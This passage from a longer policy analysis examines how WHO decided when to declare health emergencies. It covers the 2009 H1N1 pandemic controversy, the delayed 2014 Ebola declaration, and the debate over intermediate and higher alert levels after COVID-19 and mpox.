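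Seasonal influenza kills between 290,000 and 650,000 people in an ordinary year by WHO's current estimate, which counts only respiratory deaths, so the critics are right that the 2009 total was unremarkable. But seasonal influenza kills mostly old people, while Dawood's team estimated that four-fifths of the 2009 deaths were among people under 65. In the United States, according to Fineberg's committee, the risk of death was seven times higher than in a typical season for children and twelve times higher for working-age adults. A death count doesn't reflect this difference in age, though someone who dies at 30 loses far more years of life than someone who dies at 85. Even so, the 2009 pandemic was much milder than those of 1957 and 1968, which killed between one and four million people each, and far milder than that of 1918, which killed between 20 and 50 million.

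### The dispute over the definition

Wolfgang Wodarg, the German doctor and former parliamentarian behind the "Faked pandemics" motion, told the inquiry that WHO had been able to declare a pandemic only because it had changed the definition. His side could cite a WHO web page that, until 4 May 2009, described an influenza pandemic as causing epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO deleted those words that day without marking the change, and the next day it added that pandemics can be mild or severe.

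WHO replied that the page had only described pandemics and that the formal definition had always been based on spread. This was a poor defence. Doshi found that the deleted phrase had been at the top of WHO's pandemic preparedness page since early 2003, although a WHO press release said "some months", and that WHO removed it after a question from a CNN reporter. He also found no formal definition in the guidelines of 1999, 2005 and 2009, and Fineberg's committee found no explicit one. The committee accepted that WHO could reasonably deny having changed the definition, but said that the unannounced edit had invited suspicion and that WHO had been reluctant to admit its part in the confusion.

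The deleted words still had no bearing on the declaration, because the criteria for phase 6 came from the guidelines. These had given severity a smaller role over a decade. The 1999 plan required signs that serious illness and death were likely "in at least one segment of the population". The 2005 plan listed severity among the factors that might help to distinguish phases 3, 4 and 5, but described phase 6 only by transmission. The 2009 plan treated severity as a separate matter for WHO to assess and report. WHO began the 2009 revision in November 2007 and released a draft for public comment in October 2008, about six months before anyone identified the new virus, so the revision cannot have been an improvised response to H1N1.

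The older wording probably would not have prevented the declaration. Reports of young, previously healthy Mexicans in intensive care could arguably have met even the 1999 test. Doshi points to a different change that supports the critics' case better. The 2005 plan applied to new subtypes of influenza, and the 2009 virus belonged to H1N1, a subtype already in general circulation. The 2009 plan required only a new "reassortant", meaning a virus that mixes genes from different strains. On this reading, WHO did lower the threshold shortly before it declared a pandemic, but it did so by relaxing the test of novelty. That change has a medical rationale because the human population lacked immunity to the new virus, although people over 65 turned out to have some protection.

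Doshi has a deeper objection to any definition that leaves out severity. Governments write pandemic plans, separate from their yearly influenza programmes, because they expect a pandemic to be worse. If the word refers only to spread, it is unclear why a pandemic should need its own plan. Fineberg's committee preferred to keep the definition and publish a measure of severity alongside it. That would answer Doshi's objection if governments wrote both measures into their plans, but in 2009 they had only the phases.

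### Sleeping contracts and surplus vaccine

After the avian influenza scare, several European governments signed what Flynn calls "sleeping contracts" with vaccine manufacturers, some of them in 2006 and 2007. The contracts would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. The declaration called for no new kind of public health action, but it committed these governments to very large purchases. JP Morgan analysts expected manufacturers to make between $7 billion and $10 billion from the vaccines.

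France ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million of them. By March 2010 it had vaccinated 5.7 million people and still held 25 million doses that would expire at the end of the year. The vaccines ultimately cost €365 million, or about €64 for each person vaccinated. In the United States, the Associated Press reported in July 2010 that about 40 million doses worth some $260 million had expired. The Polish government refused to buy large quantities. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, told Flynn's inquiry that the manufacturers wanted two to three times the price of seasonal vaccine and expected the state to accept full responsibility for side effects.

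Some of the surplus had little to do with how mild the disease was. Governments had planned on two doses per person, but trials later showed that one was enough for most people, which made about half of a typical order unnecessary. The first doses arrived five months after the orders, and by the time supplies were plentiful the public had lost interest. By December 2009, only about 10% of people in Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Ireland had received the vaccine. Meanwhile, many poorer countries had little or no vaccine throughout the pandemic.

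Whether the purchases were a mistake depends on how likely a severe pandemic seemed in June. The French bill was €365 million, less than €6 per inhabitant. Under the cost–loss rule, a 5% chance of a severe pandemic would justify spending that much if the vaccine then prevented a loss of more than €7.3 billion. The 1968 pandemic reduced economic output by an estimated 0.4% to 1.5%, and even a 0.4% reduction would have cost France more than €7 billion in 2009, before counting any deaths. A vaccine that arrives after five months prevents only part of the loss, so the true threshold probability was higher, but such an order was not absurd. Fukuda made the same argument to Flynn, saying that he would rather see a moderate pandemic with ample vaccine than a severe one with too little.

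But the rule doesn't justify the form the contracts took. Governments could have reserved manufacturing capacity when WHO declared the pandemic and fixed the number of doses later, once they knew more about severity and dosage. Instead, many later had to negotiate their way out of the contracts. WHO didn't write those contracts, but its advisers and officials knew that governments were building plans around its pandemic phases.

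### Paid advisers and a secret committee

On 4 June 2010, the day a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly approved Flynn's report, the *British Medical Journal* published *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. It traced links between the drug industry and the scientists who had helped WHO plan for a pandemic. Fred Hayden, for example, was receiving lecture and consultancy fees from Roche, the maker of the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), when he wrote the section on antivirals in WHO's 2004 guidelines. The guidelines advised countries considering antivirals to stockpile them in advance. Hayden said that experts had filled out declarations of interest for the meeting behind the guidelines. WHO published none of these, and Chan's office refused the journalists' request to see them.

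WHO was even more secretive about its Emergency Committee. It had named only one of the 16 members, the chairman John Mackenzie, saying that anonymity protected the others from outside pressure. Cohen and Carter identified three more. One of the three, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees in 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, which made both a pandemic vaccine and an antiviral.

None of this proves that money influenced the declaration. Medical Xpress (2010) noted that the journalists offered no direct evidence that industry ties had shaped WHO's advice to buy drugs and vaccines, and CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* reported WHO's repeated denials. Fineberg's committee interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives, had free access to internal documents, and found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial interests trying to influence decisions.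 Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser to it had declared potential conflicts of interest, but WHO judged none serious enough to exclude anyone.

Fineberg's committee could have been more independent of WHO. According to Cohen and Carter, 13 of its 29 members were on the roster of experts from which WHO draws its emergency committees. Mackenzie was a member at first, and so was reviewing advice he had helped to give, until he resigned partway through the review.

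The timing of the declaration is better evidence, because it doesn't rely on anyone being independent. Advisers who wanted to activate vaccine contracts would have pressed for phase 6 as soon as the criteria allowed. The Fineberg committee found that WHO instead waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. Flynn's own report supports this, recording that China, Britain, Japan and about a dozen other governments had urged WHO to be very cautious about declaring a pandemic. A simpler motive also fits the facts, since officials whose job is to prevent disease will usually prefer too much protection to too little.

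The conflicts of interest matter more for the antiviral stockpiles, which governments had begun to build based on 2004 guidance. Pekka Kurki, who helped to assess oseltamivir for the European Medicines Agency, told Cohen and Carter that the drug's effects were clear but "not very impressive", and that the trials had not shown an effect on serious complications. Readers of the guidance therefore had good reason to want to know who was paying its author.

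WHO published the names and interests of the committee's members on 10 August 2010, when the pandemic was over. WHO normally keeps experts' names secret during meetings that last a day and releases them afterwards, and it had applied the same rule to a committee that sat for more than fifteen months. Fineberg's committee concluded that the secrecy increased the suspicions it was supposed to prevent.

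### The false alarm of 1976

An earlier influenza alarm in the United States, in 1976, proved false. Early that year a swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Experts saw a resemblance to the 1918 virus, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn, but the virus never spread beyond the base. In December the government suspended the campaign after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies put the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

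Critics of the 2009 alert can claim at most that it overstated the pandemic's severity, because the pandemic did come. In 1976 the feared pandemic never came, so the vaccine caused side effects with no benefit to offset them.

Even that claim needs care, because WHO did not call the disease severe. On 11 May it wrote on its website that the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people outside Mexico. In her 11 June speech announcing the pandemic, Chan said that she expected it to be of moderate severity and that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms. The overstatement came mainly from the word "pandemic", which WHO had associated with mass death for six years, and from national plans that still assumed that meaning.

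Fineberg had also studied the 1976 campaign. In a 1978 book, he and the political scientist Richard Neustadt argued that officials had been wrong to treat manufacturing the vaccine and injecting people as a single decision. They could have stored the vaccine and begun injections only if the virus appeared somewhere else. Fineberg and Neustadt also warned that expert panels "tend toward 'group think' and over-selling". Flynn and Doshi both later used this line against WHO's influenza advisers.

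### Judging the decisions by what people knew

A decision's outcome alone doesn't show whether it was sound. Poland's refusal to buy vaccine looks shrewd today, but it would look reckless if the virus had become deadlier, which nobody could rule out in 2009. Fineberg's committee therefore insisted that critics use only the evidence available at the time. By that standard, some decisions of 2009 and 2010 hold up better than others.

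The PHEIC declaration is easy to defend. On 25 April officials knew of a new virus in two countries, with nearly 1,000 mostly unconfirmed cases in Mexico and 59 deaths among them. Taken literally, those figures mean that 6% of patients died, but hospitals notice severe cases first, so the true share was unknown. The declaration also placed little burden on countries. Chan asked them to watch for unusual outbreaks of influenza-like illness and severe pneumonia, and two days later she advised them not to close borders. Under the cost–loss rule, a small chance of a deadly pandemic was enough to justify such requests.

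By June the evidence was more mixed. A study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico found that 58 became critically ill and that 41% of those died. The disease was clearly dangerous to some young adults, but hospital figures show little about people who caught the virus and stayed at home. Governments could not wait for better data, because a vaccine ordered in September would have come too late for the northern winter. In August a panel of scientific advisers to the US president still considered 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths possible. The middle of that range was about five times the eventual estimate, but the panel's assessment shows that experts outside WHO shared its fears well after it declared phase 6.

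The critics have a stronger case about how WHO responded as evidence accumulated. The southern hemisphere had its winter between June and September, and health systems there mostly coped. Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007, said that the organisation failed that summer to read the signs from the south. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer complained to Cohen and Carter that WHO kept its estimate of two billion likely cases even after the winter season in Australia and New Zealand. He cited one or two infections per 1,000 people, but these were probably laboratory-confirmed cases, which miss most infections just as confirmed deaths miss most deaths. If so, his comparison is weaker than it sounds. Still, WHO could have published a revised range, and the Parliamentary Assembly was right to criticise its reluctance to revise its outlook.

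WHO can also be faulted, without hindsight, for lacking a usable measure of severity. In its April 2009 guidelines, it promised an early assessment and listed possible indicators, such as the share of patients who die. Doshi reports that WHO briefly considered adding a severity index to the phases before it declared phase 6, but dropped the idea as too complex. Severity was certainly difficult to measure. Mexico at first admitted every patient to hospital to slow the spread, so its admission rate was no guide to how ill people were, and many countries had no baseline from earlier years. But WHO went on to use the words "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, sometimes for a patient's illness and sometimes for the pandemic as a whole. A rough range, with its uncertainty stated, would have served governments better, especially those about to decide how much vaccine to buy.

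WHO could also have avoided, at the time, editing the web page without notice and keeping the committee anonymous. Both damaged trust that it would need in the next emergency. After declaring phase 6, WHO stopped its routine press conferences on the pandemic, just when governments and the public most needed to hear that wide spread did not imply severe disease.

WHO then kept phase 6 for 14 months. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control scaled down its crisis management in January 2010, while Fukuda was warning that another large wave could still reach Europe. Caution about a second wave was reasonable in January but harder to justify by the summer. Because the phases measured only spread, evidence that the disease was mild could not lower the alert.

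## The late declaration on Ebola in 2014

Four years after WHO ended the H1N1 pandemic alert, critics accused it of the opposite mistake, declaring an emergency too late. WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare a PHEIC until August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it, and in some earlier outbreaks it had killed up to 90% of patients. No licensed vaccine or treatment existed at the time.

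### From Guinea to Lagos

The outbreak began in December 2013 in a forested part of Guinea near the borders with Liberia and Sierra Leone. It spread for about three months before a laboratory identified the virus. Much of what is known about WHO's internal debate comes from emails and memos that the Associated Press obtained and described in CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. The August figures below come from WHO's (2014) statement declaring the emergency.

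| Date in 2014 | Event | Reported toll so far |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 March | WHO announces Ebola in Guinea | 111 suspected cases, 79 deaths |
| Mid-April | WHO's own experts ask Geneva for reinforcements | At least 100 deaths in Guinea |
| 4–10 June | Staff in Africa propose a PHEIC; senior officials advise Chan against it | About 440 cases |
| Mid to late June | Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, warns that the outbreak is out of control | 528 cases, 337 deaths |
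| 8 August | Chan declares a PHEIC | 1,711 cases, 932 deaths |

These figures include both confirmed and suspected cases. They also understate the outbreak, because many families hid sick relatives and Guinea's health ministry reported only confirmed cases to WHO for a time.

WHO's Africa office recognised the danger early. A memo to its director on 25 March noted that the virus was new to Guinea, that health workers were dying, and that infections had been reported in Liberia and Sierra Leone. That spring WHO rated the outbreak grade 2 on its three-level internal scale. The grade determines how much support WHO sends but does not alert other governments.

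In mid-April Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, wrote to WHO headquarters in Geneva that many staff at a hospital in Conakry, Guinea's capital, had been exposed to the virus. He called the known cases "the tip of an iceberg". Pierre Formenty, a specialist WHO then sent to Guinea, reported that patients were appearing all over the city with no known link to other cases, so part of the epidemic was hidden. Earlier that month, a WHO spokesman had said publicly that the outbreak was no different from previous ones.

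Then the number of new cases fell. Guinea recorded no more than 50 a week in May, and Liberia recorded none between 9 April and the end of May. Guinea's health minister told the World Health Assembly that the outbreak was essentially under control. By early May WHO had 113 experts in the region, compared with two to five in a typical earlier outbreak, but it began to wind down the deployment in mid-May.

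Case counts had fallen partly because people were avoiding the clinics. Armand Sprecher, an MSF doctor, later explained that his colleagues in southern Guinea were admitting few patients, and those who came were so ill that they could no longer hide it and soon died. When an outbreak is really ending, he said, clinics admit many people with suspicious symptoms, but few of them have Ebola. A rule such as CUSUM would have shown the same misleading fall, because it uses only reported cases.

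Many experts outside WHO were also reassured by the record of earlier outbreaks. The two dozen or so before this one had infected about 2,200 people in total, and all had ended after fairly simple measures such as isolating patients and burying the dead safely. Given that record, it was reasonable in May to expect this outbreak to end too. But earlier outbreaks had not spread across three countries with weak health systems and highly mobile populations.

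By June there was much less reason for optimism. Guinea and Sierra Leone recorded about 150 new infections between 28 May and 10 June, and Liberia soon had new cases too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) activated its emergency operations centre on 9 July. On 20 July a Liberian-American traveller, Patrick Sawyer, collapsed at the airport in Lagos, Nigeria, and started an outbreak there. Ten days later MSF's president, Joanne Liu, urged Chan in person to declare an emergency. The Emergency Committee met for the first time on 6 and 7 August and unanimously agreed that the outbreak met the conditions for a PHEIC.

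### The case against declaring in June

On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, told Sylvie Briand, head of the department for pandemic and epidemic diseases in Geneva, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring a PHEIC. Briand replied the next day that she was against it. On 10 June she, Keiji Fukuda and others sent Chan a memo advising against it too.

- The affected countries could see a declaration, or even a meeting of the Emergency Committee, as "a hostile act".
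- A declaration could therefore hamper cooperation with those countries, on which WHO relied for information and access.
- WHO would have to issue recommendations, which Briand thought could hurt the countries without improving public health. She later told the Associated Press that for a developing country a declaration was "sort of a death warrant".
- A declaration would not help to control the epidemic at that stage. Briand regarded it as a last resort and preferred "other diplomatic means for now".

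The officials also described the outbreak as a sub-regional problem, although they warned in the same memo that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. WHO later developed this argument in talking points described in CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. It said that because people crossed the borders between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone so freely, it had wanted to see whether countries without such constant traffic were at risk. By WHO's account, the outbreak met the threshold only when Sawyer flew to Nigeria.

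WHO's spokeswoman Margaret Harris denied in 2015 that politics had played any role, and said that people had misread the documents. Her denial is hard to accept, because officials had also discussed the mining industry and the possible effect on the pilgrimage to Mecca. Briand's concern about poor countries' economies was partly humanitarian, but she was still weighing something other than the risk of spread.

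### How the reasons held up

The fear of offending governments had some basis. In 1970 WHO's Director-General announced a cholera outbreak in Guinea that the government had not officially reported, and member states rebuked him for it. In 2014, when Liberia's president eventually appealed for international help, the leaders of Guinea and Sierra Leone reportedly criticised her.

But by June the cooperation WHO was protecting was already poor. Formenty believed that Guinean officials were withholding suspected cases to reassure foreign mine workers, and the government had publicly criticised WHO for publishing figures that differed from its own. Guinea's spokesman denied that officials had ever hidden the outbreak's extent. When the Emergency Committee met in August, Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria all took part and presented their control measures. This is only weak evidence that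 they would have accepted a declaration in June, since by then they needed outside help far more than they had two months earlier.

WHO's recommendations were less harmful than Briand had feared. In August WHO advised against any general ban on travel or trade. It asked the affected countries to screen departing travellers and to stop people with Ebola, and their contacts, from travelling abroad except for medical evacuation. Chan could have made similar recommendations in June, so having to issue recommendations was not in itself a good reason to wait.

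Other governments did the damage by ignoring this advice. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, outside experts whom Chan appointed in March 2015 to review WHO's response, found that more than 40 countries significantly interfered with international traffic in ways that WHO had not recommended. The countries affected by Ebola suffered economically and had trouble getting the staff and supplies they needed. Briand was therefore right that a declaration could hurt them, and the cost of declaring, C in the cost–loss rule, was well above zero.

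However, waiting did not prevent travel restrictions. Neighbouring countries were already imposing them before August, and a larger outbreak gave the rest of the world more reason to do so. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) partly attributes the restrictions to the failures of WHO and the affected countries. Under the treaty, states accept limits on their travel and trade measures in return for early reporting and a competent response. When they got neither, they had little patience with WHO telling them to respect those limits. This doesn't prove that they would have followed WHO's advice if it had declared an emergency in June. About 40 governments also went beyond its advice during the H1N1 pandemic, which it had declared an emergency almost at once.

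The sub-regional argument is the weakest. Under the treaty, the test is whether an event is a risk to other states through international spread, and by June the virus had reached three states. The treaty makes no exception for neighbours with busy borders, so WHO was in effect applying a stricter threshold than the treaty's. Christopher Stokes, MSF's general director, told the Associated Press that it made no sense to regard an epidemic in three countries as anything but international. In August the committee cited weak health systems, movement across borders and infections among health workers, all of which WHO had known about for months.

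The claim that a declaration would not help control the disease is harder to dismiss, and how much harm the delay did depends largely on whether that claim was true.

### What two months of delay cost

Sixty-five days passed between Manga's email and the declaration. In September 2014 WHO's Ebola Response Team, a group of epidemiologists, published estimates of how quickly cases were doubling in each country. The last column applies the earlier formula for growth during a delay.

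| Country | Doubling time | Growth in 65 days |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 15.7 days | 18 times |
| Liberia | 23.6 days | 7 times |
| Sierra Leone | 30.2 days | 4 times |

These estimates describe the epidemic around September and do not all fit the summer. Guinea's reported cases rose by only about a quarter between mid-June and early August, so the figure of 18 is much too high for that period. The regional totals are a better guide. They grew from about 440 reported cases on 10 June to 1,711 on 4 August, doubling every 28 days. At that rate, the epidemic grew about fivefold in 65 days.

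The epidemic caused more than 28,000 reported cases and about 11,300 deaths. If the whole international response had come 65 days earlier, when the epidemic was a fifth of the size, and had worked just as well, the final toll might also have been about a fifth as large. That would have saved roughly 9,000 lives. This estimate is close to an upper limit because it assumes that governments would have sent the same troops, money and doctors in early summer, and that frightened communities would have changed their behaviour just as early.

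In a 2015 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Adam Kucharski and colleagues estimated that the extra treatment beds opened in Sierra Leone had prevented about 57,000 cases by early February 2015, including cases that would have gone unreported. They estimated that opening the same beds a month earlier would have prevented another 12,500 cases in that country alone.

But Kucharski's team measured the effect of beds, which a declaration does not supply. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, argued that an earlier declaration would not have solved the problem by itself. He said that many people had responded to the emergency by concluding that they should restrict travel, rather than by sending staff and money as might be expected. WHO also insisted that it had mounted a strong operational response long before August.

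Events in the weeks after the declaration partly support Aylward. In early September MSF was still calling the international response "lethally inadequate". The United States did not promise up to 3,000 troops until the middle of the month, and the United Nations then set up a special Ebola mission. According to *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines*, governments finally provided adequate resources because they realised that the epidemic could spread beyond Africa and threaten international security. Fewer governments feared this in June, before Sawyer's flight and the return of two infected American missionaries for treatment, so a declaration then might have brought much less help than the later one did.

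Even so, WHO's own response depended partly on the declaration. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that WHO had many suitable policies and procedures but activated them late because of its judgements about whether to declare a PHEIC. WHO did not raise the outbreak to its highest internal grade until late July. An agency can mobilise without waiting for a PHEIC, as the CDC did when it opened its emergency centre on 9 July.

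An earlier declaration could have been worthwhile even if it had sped up the response only slightly. Cases were doubling every 28 days, so if a declaration in June had brought the effective response forward by one week, the epidemic would have been about 16% smaller at each stage of that response, and about 1,800 fewer people would have died. Travel restrictions would have offset some of this gain, especially if they kept out health workers. Nobody can say reliably how much of the harm from the late response was due to the late declaration, but the possible loss of life was large enough to justify at least convening the Emergency Committee in June.

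### Who should make the decision

The two main inquiries agreed that WHO had waited too long. The panel Chan had appointed said in its first report, WHO's *Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015), that it was still unclear why warnings between about May and July had not led to an adequate response. In its final report, in July 2015, it concluded that there were "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency.

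The panel, chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam Great Britain, found that Chan and WHO's secretariat had not made independent and courageous decisions in the early months. Experienced staff had sent warnings, but these either did not reach senior leaders or did not persuade them. The panel said WHO discouraged open criticism and hoped to manage the crisis through diplomacy. *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response*, in The Christian Science Monitor, noted that the panel did not single out individuals for blame. Oyewale Tomori, a Nigerian virologist on the Emergency Committee, was harsher and called the response "an escalation of incompetence all the way to the top".

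Stocking's panel would have left the decision with the Director-General, advised by an Emergency Committee. It wanted WHO to call the committee earlier, at a new intermediate level of alert, to set deadlines for decisions and to keep an updated list of experts already cleared to serve.

The Harvard Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine convened the second inquiry, which was independent of WHO. Its co-chair, Ashish Jha, called the delay in sounding the alarm WHO's "most egregious failure" (Harvard Gazette, *An indictment of Ebola response*, 2015). The panel's report, *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015), recommended transferring the power to declare emergencies from the Director-General to a standing emergency committee that would work openly and be protected from political pressure.

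The June memo is good evidence for this proposal. The officials had advised Chan not to convene the experts because that might offend governments, so the committee had no chance to disagree with them. A standing committee could meet without anyone first having to decide that the situation was serious enough. Routine meetings would also attract less attention.

Such a committee might not have declared an emergency in June. Its members would have had the same incomplete figures from Guinea, and in May many Ebola specialists thought the outbreak was nearly over. The members might also have worried about trade restrictions, unless their mandate limited them to considering the health risk. States did not adopt the proposal, and the Director-General still makes the decision.

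### Did the criticism over H1N1 make WHO too cautious?

Some observers think WHO hesitated in 2014 because critics had attacked it for overreacting in 2009. Stocking's panel listed this criticism among the factors behind the delay, alongside worries about challenging governments, harm to the affected economies and a lack of data. It did not cite a document or witness for this point, or estimate how much the criticism mattered.

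There is some circumstantial evidence that criticism over H1N1 contributed to the delay. Chan and Fukuda had been at the centre of both episodes, and Fukuda had personally defended the H1N1 response to Flynn's inquiry. People who have been accused of frightening the world unnecessarily may well want stronger evidence before they raise another alarm. But in the emails and memo quoted by the Associated Press, officials refer to the reactions of African governments and the effects on their economies, and do not mention H1N1. Officials might avoid putting such a motive in writing, so its absence does not disprove the claim, but there is no direct evidence for it.

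Chan's other decisions also suggest that WHO was not generally afraid to declare emergencies, or to convene experts when the outcome was uncertain. In May 2014, a month before Briand's email, she declared a PHEIC over the international spread of polio. An Emergency Committee had met repeatedly since July 2013 to discuss Middle East respiratory syndrome, a newly discovered viral disease, without recommending a declaration. WHO treated Ebola differently, perhaps because polio threatened a long-running eradication programme and had an available vaccine, while specialists thought of Ebola as a local disease that burned itself out.

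Budget cuts are a better-documented problem. Member states had halved WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises for 2014 and 2015, and its outbreak department had shrunk by about a fifth in 2013. WHO was also dealing with polio, avian influenza and several humanitarian emergencies. In early June one of its scientists, Stephane Hugonnet, warned that the agency was "overwhelmed with outbreaks". These pressures help explain why WHO sent too few experienced people and paid too little attention to warnings, but they do much less to explain why officials opposed a declaration. Issuing one takes few staff and could have attracted the money and people WHO lacked.

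WHO's regional offices are largely independent of headquarters in Geneva, and Tomori complained that WHO tended to reward staff in Africa who deferred to local authorities. Poor coordination between the Africa office and headquarters probably slowed the response in the spring. But in June senior staff in Africa proposed declaring a PHEIC, and officials in Geneva resisted.

Political caution towards the affected states is the explanation for the delay that best fits the documents, because the officials gave that reason themselves. The belief that Ebola outbreaks stay small made this caution seem safe. Memories of 2009 may have reinforced both the caution and the belief, but the officials could have made the same decision without them.

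Governments had not acted on much of the advice they received after the first emergency, and this connects the two more clearly. In 2011 Fineberg's committee had recommended a $100 million emergency fund and a reserve of health workers for WHO to send to a crisis. Neither existed when Ebola reached Conakry. Stocking's panel concluded that the world would have been far better prepared for Ebola if states and WHO had carried out the committee's recommendations.

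## One emergency level or several in health alerts

In June 2014, WHO officials could either declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over Ebola, which they considered too drastic, or issue no formal alert to other governments. Reformers later proposed a level in between. In 2024, states instead added a level above the PHEIC to the International Health Regulations. WHO applied the new scale to another Ebola outbreak in May 2026.

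### The case for and against a lower level

Barbara Stocking's panel suggested in 2015 that an intermediate alert level would warn other countries and involve them earlier. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, neither WHO's outbreak news nor its internal grading of the emergency gave health ministers elsewhere formal notice to prepare. When MSF called the outbreak unprecedented at the end of March, WHO's spokesman contradicted it. Governments then went more than four months without an official alert that might have shown them which to believe.

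The cost–loss rule favours an earlier alert for low-cost preparations, but opponents of a second level reply that it would add a second boundary to argue over. Officials who feared offending governments with a PHEIC might resist a lower alert for the same reason. A Director-General under pressure could also choose the middle level as a compromise and stay there too long. Stigma would start earlier too, and if airlines and importers treated both levels alike, a country would lose trade on weaker evidence. The next government with a suspicious cluster of deaths would then have more reason to hide it.

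The value of a lower alert therefore depends largely on how other governments would react to it. If they closed their borders at either level, the cost C would be the same for both, and there would be no reason to issue the lower one on weaker evidence. If they only checked their hospitals and sent supplies, C would be small, and early alerts would be worth having even if most were false alarms. A new level also needs its own actions, which several of the six influenza phases of 2009 lacked.

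In 2016 a committee chaired by Didier Houssin, which reviewed the IHR after Ebola, recommended an "International Public Health Alert" for serious events that fell short of a PHEIC. The committee thought WHO could introduce the alert without amending the treaty, but WHO never did.

### Separate ratings for influenza

WHO redesigned its influenza scale in guidance published in 2013 and revised in 2017. The scale now has four phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. The alert phase begins when a new subtype of influenza appears in people, so influenza already has the kind of lower level that Stocking's panel wanted for other diseases. WHO now sets the phase by assessing global risk with laboratory, epidemiological and clinical data, instead of counting the regions with outbreaks. It also no longer ties national measures to the global phase. Each government assesses its own risk,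 so a country with few patients can delay measures while a pandemic spreads elsewhere.

Severity now has a separate rating. Under a 2017 method, countries assess how easily a virus spreads, how ill it makes people, and how much it strains hospitals and society, comparing each measure with their records from earlier seasons. In most countries, the 2009 virus might have scored high for spread and much lower for seriousness. Those scores would have been more useful than "phase 6" to a minister deciding how much vaccine to buy.

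The method needs several years of records, which many poorer countries lack. Even with those records, hospital data from the first weeks will over-represent severe cases. Leaving each country to judge its own risk also makes it harder to write a contract or treaty that takes effect everywhere at once, a problem negotiators returned to after COVID-19.

### How a yes-or-no rule handles disagreement

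WHO kept a single emergency level for other diseases. By June 2019, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had killed more than 1,400 people and had just spread to Uganda. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that WHO called the outbreak an "extraordinary event" of deep concern but did not declare an emergency. The outbreak seemed to meet at least two of the three parts of the definition, because it was extraordinary and had spread internationally. Preben Aavitsland, the acting chair of the Emergency Committee, argued that a declaration would bring little benefit and might do harm. The reasoning was much the same as in 2014, although the response on the ground was far larger. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor as Director-General, declared a PHEIC a month later, after a case reached the city of Goma on the Rwandan border.

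WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 split almost evenly when it first met on 22 and 23 January 2020. WHO then knew of 581 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, nearly all in China. Several members thought it too early to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) because of its "restrictive and binary nature", and the committee asked WHO to explore an intermediate level. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency that week. He declared one on 30 January, after the committee met again that day and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC. By then the virus was spreading between people in several countries outside China, and confirmed cases had risen thirteenfold to 7,818, partly because of more testing.

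A yes-or-no rule hides how close a decision to declare an emergency is. If every member of a committee thinks there is a 45% chance that an outbreak meets the definition, the committee may unanimously advise against declaring an emergency, and at 55% it may unanimously advise in favour. Governments that hear only the result would see a reversal after a small change in the evidence. WHO reduced this problem in January 2020 by disclosing that the experts disagreed, but disagreement has no official consequences.

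Members of WHO's emergency committee would probably have agreed on a lower alert on 23 January, but it probably would not have changed much. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19, thought that the outbreak already met the criteria for a PHEIC, WHO's highest alert, by 22 January. But it also found that many governments chose to wait and see after the PHEIC was declared, and so lost most of February. Those governments would hardly have done more in response to a weaker alert.

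WHO's emergency committee disagreed about mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, and further evidence did not settle the disagreement. In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring an international emergency, with a few members dissenting. WHO then knew of about 3,000 cases in 47 countries. When the committee met again in July, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, but only five deaths. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Opponents pointed to low severity, the concentration of cases among men who have sex with men, and the risk of stigma. Supporters thought the outbreak met all three parts of the definition of an international emergency and that there was still time to stop it.

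Tedros declared mpox a PHEIC on 23 July 2022, the first time a Director-General had declared one without the committee's backing. Cases fell from August and the emergency ended in May 2023, but vaccination, immunity from infection and changes in behaviour all contributed, so the fall is weak evidence that the declaration worked. The episode shows that a binary rule need not lead to deadlock if one person has clear authority to decide. It also meant that WHO applied the same label to mpox, which had killed five people, as to COVID-19, which had by then killed millions.

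### Why states added a higher level

A second IHR review committee, which reported on COVID-19 in 2021, proposed a "World Alert and Response Notice". WHO would issue it for events that needed urgent action but might not qualify as a PHEIC. The notice would explain the risk and what countries should do. In January 2022 the United States proposed adding an intermediate alert to the IHR, along with regional emergencies that WHO's regional directors could declare.

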